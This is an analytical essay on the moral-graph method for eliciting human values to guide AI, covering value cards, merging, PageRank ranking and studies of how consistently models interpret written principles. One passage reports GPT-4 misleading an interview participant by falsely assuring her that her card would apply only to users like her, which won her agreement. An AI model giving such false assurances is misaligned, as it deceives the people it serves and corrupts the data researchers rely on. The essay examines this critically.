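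A card's title is a value label, and its list puts an interpretation of that label into words. Marta's card for fairness might list the hours each flatmate spends cleaning, and Jonas's might list the nights each spends in the flat, so nobody would mistake the two values for one. In this way, the people who hold the values split the contested label themselves.

A card listing things to attend to contains less information than a table of scores. Wade and Irene could both write "how likely anyone here is to get shot" and still disagree about guns, because they expect guns to have different effects. This is partly an advantage, because a card, unlike a score, can separate what people mean from what they believe. But we can't tell from the card alone what its owner wants done.

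It is also hard to say how much detail a card needs. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two people who judge a polluting factory by the same abstract value, the good of the community. One defends the factory because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because it damages the environment. A card that listed "effects on the community" would suit them both, so it would have to mention jobs or clean air to tell them apart.

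### From interview to graph

Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants advice, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The procedure then has five steps:

1. **Interview.** The language model GPT-4 asks what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
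2. **Card.** Once the participant has described what they attend to, GPT-4 drafts a card.
3. **Merging.** Before the participant sees the draft, software looks for an existing card that states the same value. If it finds one, the participant sees that card instead.
4. **Comparison.** GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and answers whether the person became wiser: yes, no or not sure.
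5. **Graph.** If a majority answers yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. Each arrow has a context, such as "when advising someone in distress".

Value *A* counts as wiser than value *B* in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by *A* no longer needs *B* there. This may be because *A* clarifies what was important about *B*, or because it balances *B* against something else that matters.

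To find the best cards for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. The algorithm passes support along the arrows, so if some participants think *A* wiser than *B* and others think *D* wiser than *A*, the votes for *A* also count in favour of *D*.

### The trial and what followed

*OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023) first reported the trial, which OpenAI funded. The sample was representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes. According to the 2024 paper, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. Two other samples of 300 people used Polis, a website where participants write statements and vote on one another's, and gave lower ratings on every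 relevant question.

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of these participants, 89% thought their card's position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes this result as people endorsing the wiser card ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think their card's position is fair without preferring the wiser card.

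The graph is far from a complete ranking. Its 85 cards form 3,570 pairs, and arrows connect at most 100 of them. The 500 people read three stories each and gave about 1,500 answers, so the average arrow is based on 15 answers at most. That may be enough for a trial, but it is little evidence for calling one value wiser than another on behalf of a country.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, though they wrote that they were fine-tuning one on a larger graph. Later in 2024 their institute, the Meaning Alignment Institute, released a small model called *WiseLLama-8B* without an accompanying paper. It was trained on synthetic conversations in which a language model worked out what to attend to, rather than on participants' cards.

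In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the moral graph as an example of structured value models, which they call "still mostly theoretical". They leave open whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations. The 2024 paper had already named Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where the results might differ. In *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord favoured Anthropic's long description of Claude's character over OpenAI's list of rules, again preferring values described at length.

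### When two cards count as one

If the graph includes everyone who arrived at a card, about 485 people share 85 cards, an average of nearly six people per card. Merging would then have greatly reduced the number of separate cards.

The software first converts the lists into embeddings, which are strings of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It ignores the titles. A language model then decides whether a new card and a nearby one meet four conditions:

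- Someone following one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- The author of one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

This is a strict standard, but two of the conditions depend on what the people who wrote the cards would feel or agree to. Those people never meet, so the model predicts their answers. As a check, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards about the merged cards, and 95% felt that theirs represented them well.

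That figure is reassuring about how each person relates to the card, but people weren't asked about the others who share it. Two people can accept the same text and understand it differently. The order in which people arrive also matters, because the first person to describe a value supplies the wording and everyone matched to it later only has to approve it. They may approve wording they would never have chosen.

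An interview in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. The participant first answered the abortion question by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. After several questions, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", whose list includes actions that align with the user's religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide how the chatbot interacted with every user. She refused again, then agreed, saying "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

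The card has no such condition. Suppose a hospital chaplain who wants to support patients of every faith took part in the same trial. The chaplain could accept "Religious Adherence" as it stands, and software comparing only the lists would have no basis for separating the two. They would agree about the Christian girl but disagree if a Muslim girl asked the same question.

GPT-4 also misled the participant by telling her that the card would apply only to conversations with people like her. Edelman and Klingefjord wanted a single model that would work for people across the political spectrum. She accepted the card partly because of this assurance. If she then reported feeling well represented, her answer would count as evidence for a card that left out a condition she had insisted on.

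Klingefjord and colleagues see the interviews as a way to get past ideological slogans to the values behind them. That seems right for part of this conversation, in which the participant also spoke about fear, regret and considering other people. But her restriction to Christians was part of what she meant by following one's faith, not a slogan, and it disappeared because the card was more general than her value.

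Another result from the trial may point to the same problem. Participants chose which cards would be wise to use for their question, from a set that included cards written for the other two questions. They picked cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time they saw them, and cards written for another question 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are general enough to suit almost any conversation, which would make them easy to merge and accept.

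### Judging wisdom from a story

The comparisons require people to understand the cards in the same way, and GPT-4 helps them a lot with this. Before writing a story, it determines what the two values were "really about" and what the person in the story came to understand.

One pair from the parenting question is "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". In GPT-4's story, the narrator wanted to instil discipline to foster achievement and personal growth, then realised that curiosity could be a stronger source of both. A reader who accepts this account of discipline will probably agree that the narrator became wiser. But a sense of achievement is only one of four items on the discipline card. A parent who values discipline because it helps a child keep promises might think the narrator had simply stopped caring about discipline.

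Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar distinction, in that they want to record gains in wisdom but not shifts in focus, where someone decides that a different thing is important. Whether the story describes a gain in wisdom or a shift in focus depends on what discipline is for, and GPT-4's output sets that purpose before anyone votes.

They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that this needs more study. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked whether they had data on what happens when the procedure changes in sensible ways. One such change would be to give half the readers a story in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

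Differences in understanding can also build up from one arrow to the next. Suppose one group judges curiosity wiser than discipline because they take discipline to mean punishment. Another group judges patience wiser than curiosity because they take curiosity to mean letting a child do whatever interests him. PageRank passes the first group's support on to patience, although the two groups had different ideas of curiosity and the first group never considered patience. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that support can be passed on this way, and they say this assumption needs further testing.

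### One written rule, several readers

A card fixes an interpretation if different readers apply it the same way. There are no figures on how consistently readers apply the cards, but several recent studies have tested this for shorter principles, mostly with language models as the readers.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Five other language models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in more than 85%.

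If each of the five models independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.50. So fairly small differences between the models can produce disagreement in half of the conversations, but not in 85%.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Claude found fault with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Two models gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair. Overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers traced most disagreements to different interpretations of the spec's principles, not to mistakes.

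Some disagreement would occur even with a single reader, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had language models derive principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Six models then applied a sample of the principles to such pairs, deciding whether each principle was relevant and which response it favoured.

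| | Two different models | One model asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Agree on which response it favours, if both think it applies | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Two models disagreed about the better response 27.8% of the time, but one model disagreed with itself 19.5% of the time. Using a different model therefore accounts for about 8 points, less than a third of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement looks like inconsistency within each model, although the differences in interpretation are real and Clifford and colleagues call them substantial.

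People also apply the same words differently, as physicians often did when they labelled clinical recommendations. That study used single words as labels, so it can't show how much a fuller description would have helped.

The evidence on whether better wording helps is mixed. Clifford and colleagues had a model rewrite weak principles after seeing examples of where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between models on which response was better rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. They think the new principles were less ambiguous but more complex, which caused problems, especially for the weakest model.

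He and colleagues had much more success, but their readers were one model given twelve different sets of instructions, based on ways of interpreting laws such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. They reworded rules to get these twelve readers to agree. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the readers agree, 0.41 when one of the twelve dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033, equivalent to going from one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every twelfth conversation.

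Some of this agreement may come from making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly complies with the new version but perhaps not with the original, so readers who disagreed about whether it complied now agree. Most of the seven people who checked the rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a rule requiring opposition to slavery expresses a different commitment from one that permits silence.

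Instructions on how to read a rule don't fully settle its meaning either, although He and colleagues found that these instructions often made the five models more consistent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who noted that such instructions are "themselves general rules for the use of language" and so need interpreting too. A card also needs interpreting, because it explains a word like "curiosity" by listing things to attend to, such as opportunities to guide someone towards their passions, and readers can disagree about what counts as an opportunity or a passion.

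Edelman and colleagues criticise plain written principles on similar grounds. In their example, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts instead. Edelman and colleagues want values to have more structure than a sentence, and a card does add some, because it belongs to a context and directs attention to particular things. But the "Igniting Curiosity" card would clearly rule out only supplying the answers, since refusing and explaining could both encourage a curious student.

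These studies are an imperfect guide to the cards. Most of the principles they tested were a single sentence, the readers were models that are now well behind the best, and a card's list of four things to attend to may well be easier to apply than "be helpful". Ambiguity can also be useful. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) points out that it can let people who share broad goals compromise now and argue about the details later. A merged card may allow such a compromise between the chaplain and the participant who wanted to advise only Christians, as long as nobody mistakes the compromise for a shared interpretation.

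Other researchers do more to check a description of someone's values than ask whether the person likes it. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants spent 90 minutes examining values that a language model had drawn from their conversations. Where these differed from their own account, they discussed whether they had a blind spot or the model had made a mistake. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a protocol in which a language model helps write a moral profile of each participant. Researchers then test how well the profile predicts that person's decisions in new scenarios.

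A prediction test would suit merged cards well. Researchers could show everyone who shares the "Religious Adherence" card several possible replies to a Muslim girl considering an abortion, and ask which reply best follows the card. If participants agreed with each other about as often as one person gives the same answer when asked twice, the researchers would have good reason to treat the card as one value. If participants split over whether to encourage her in her faith, the card would need dividing, even if each of them felt it represented them well.
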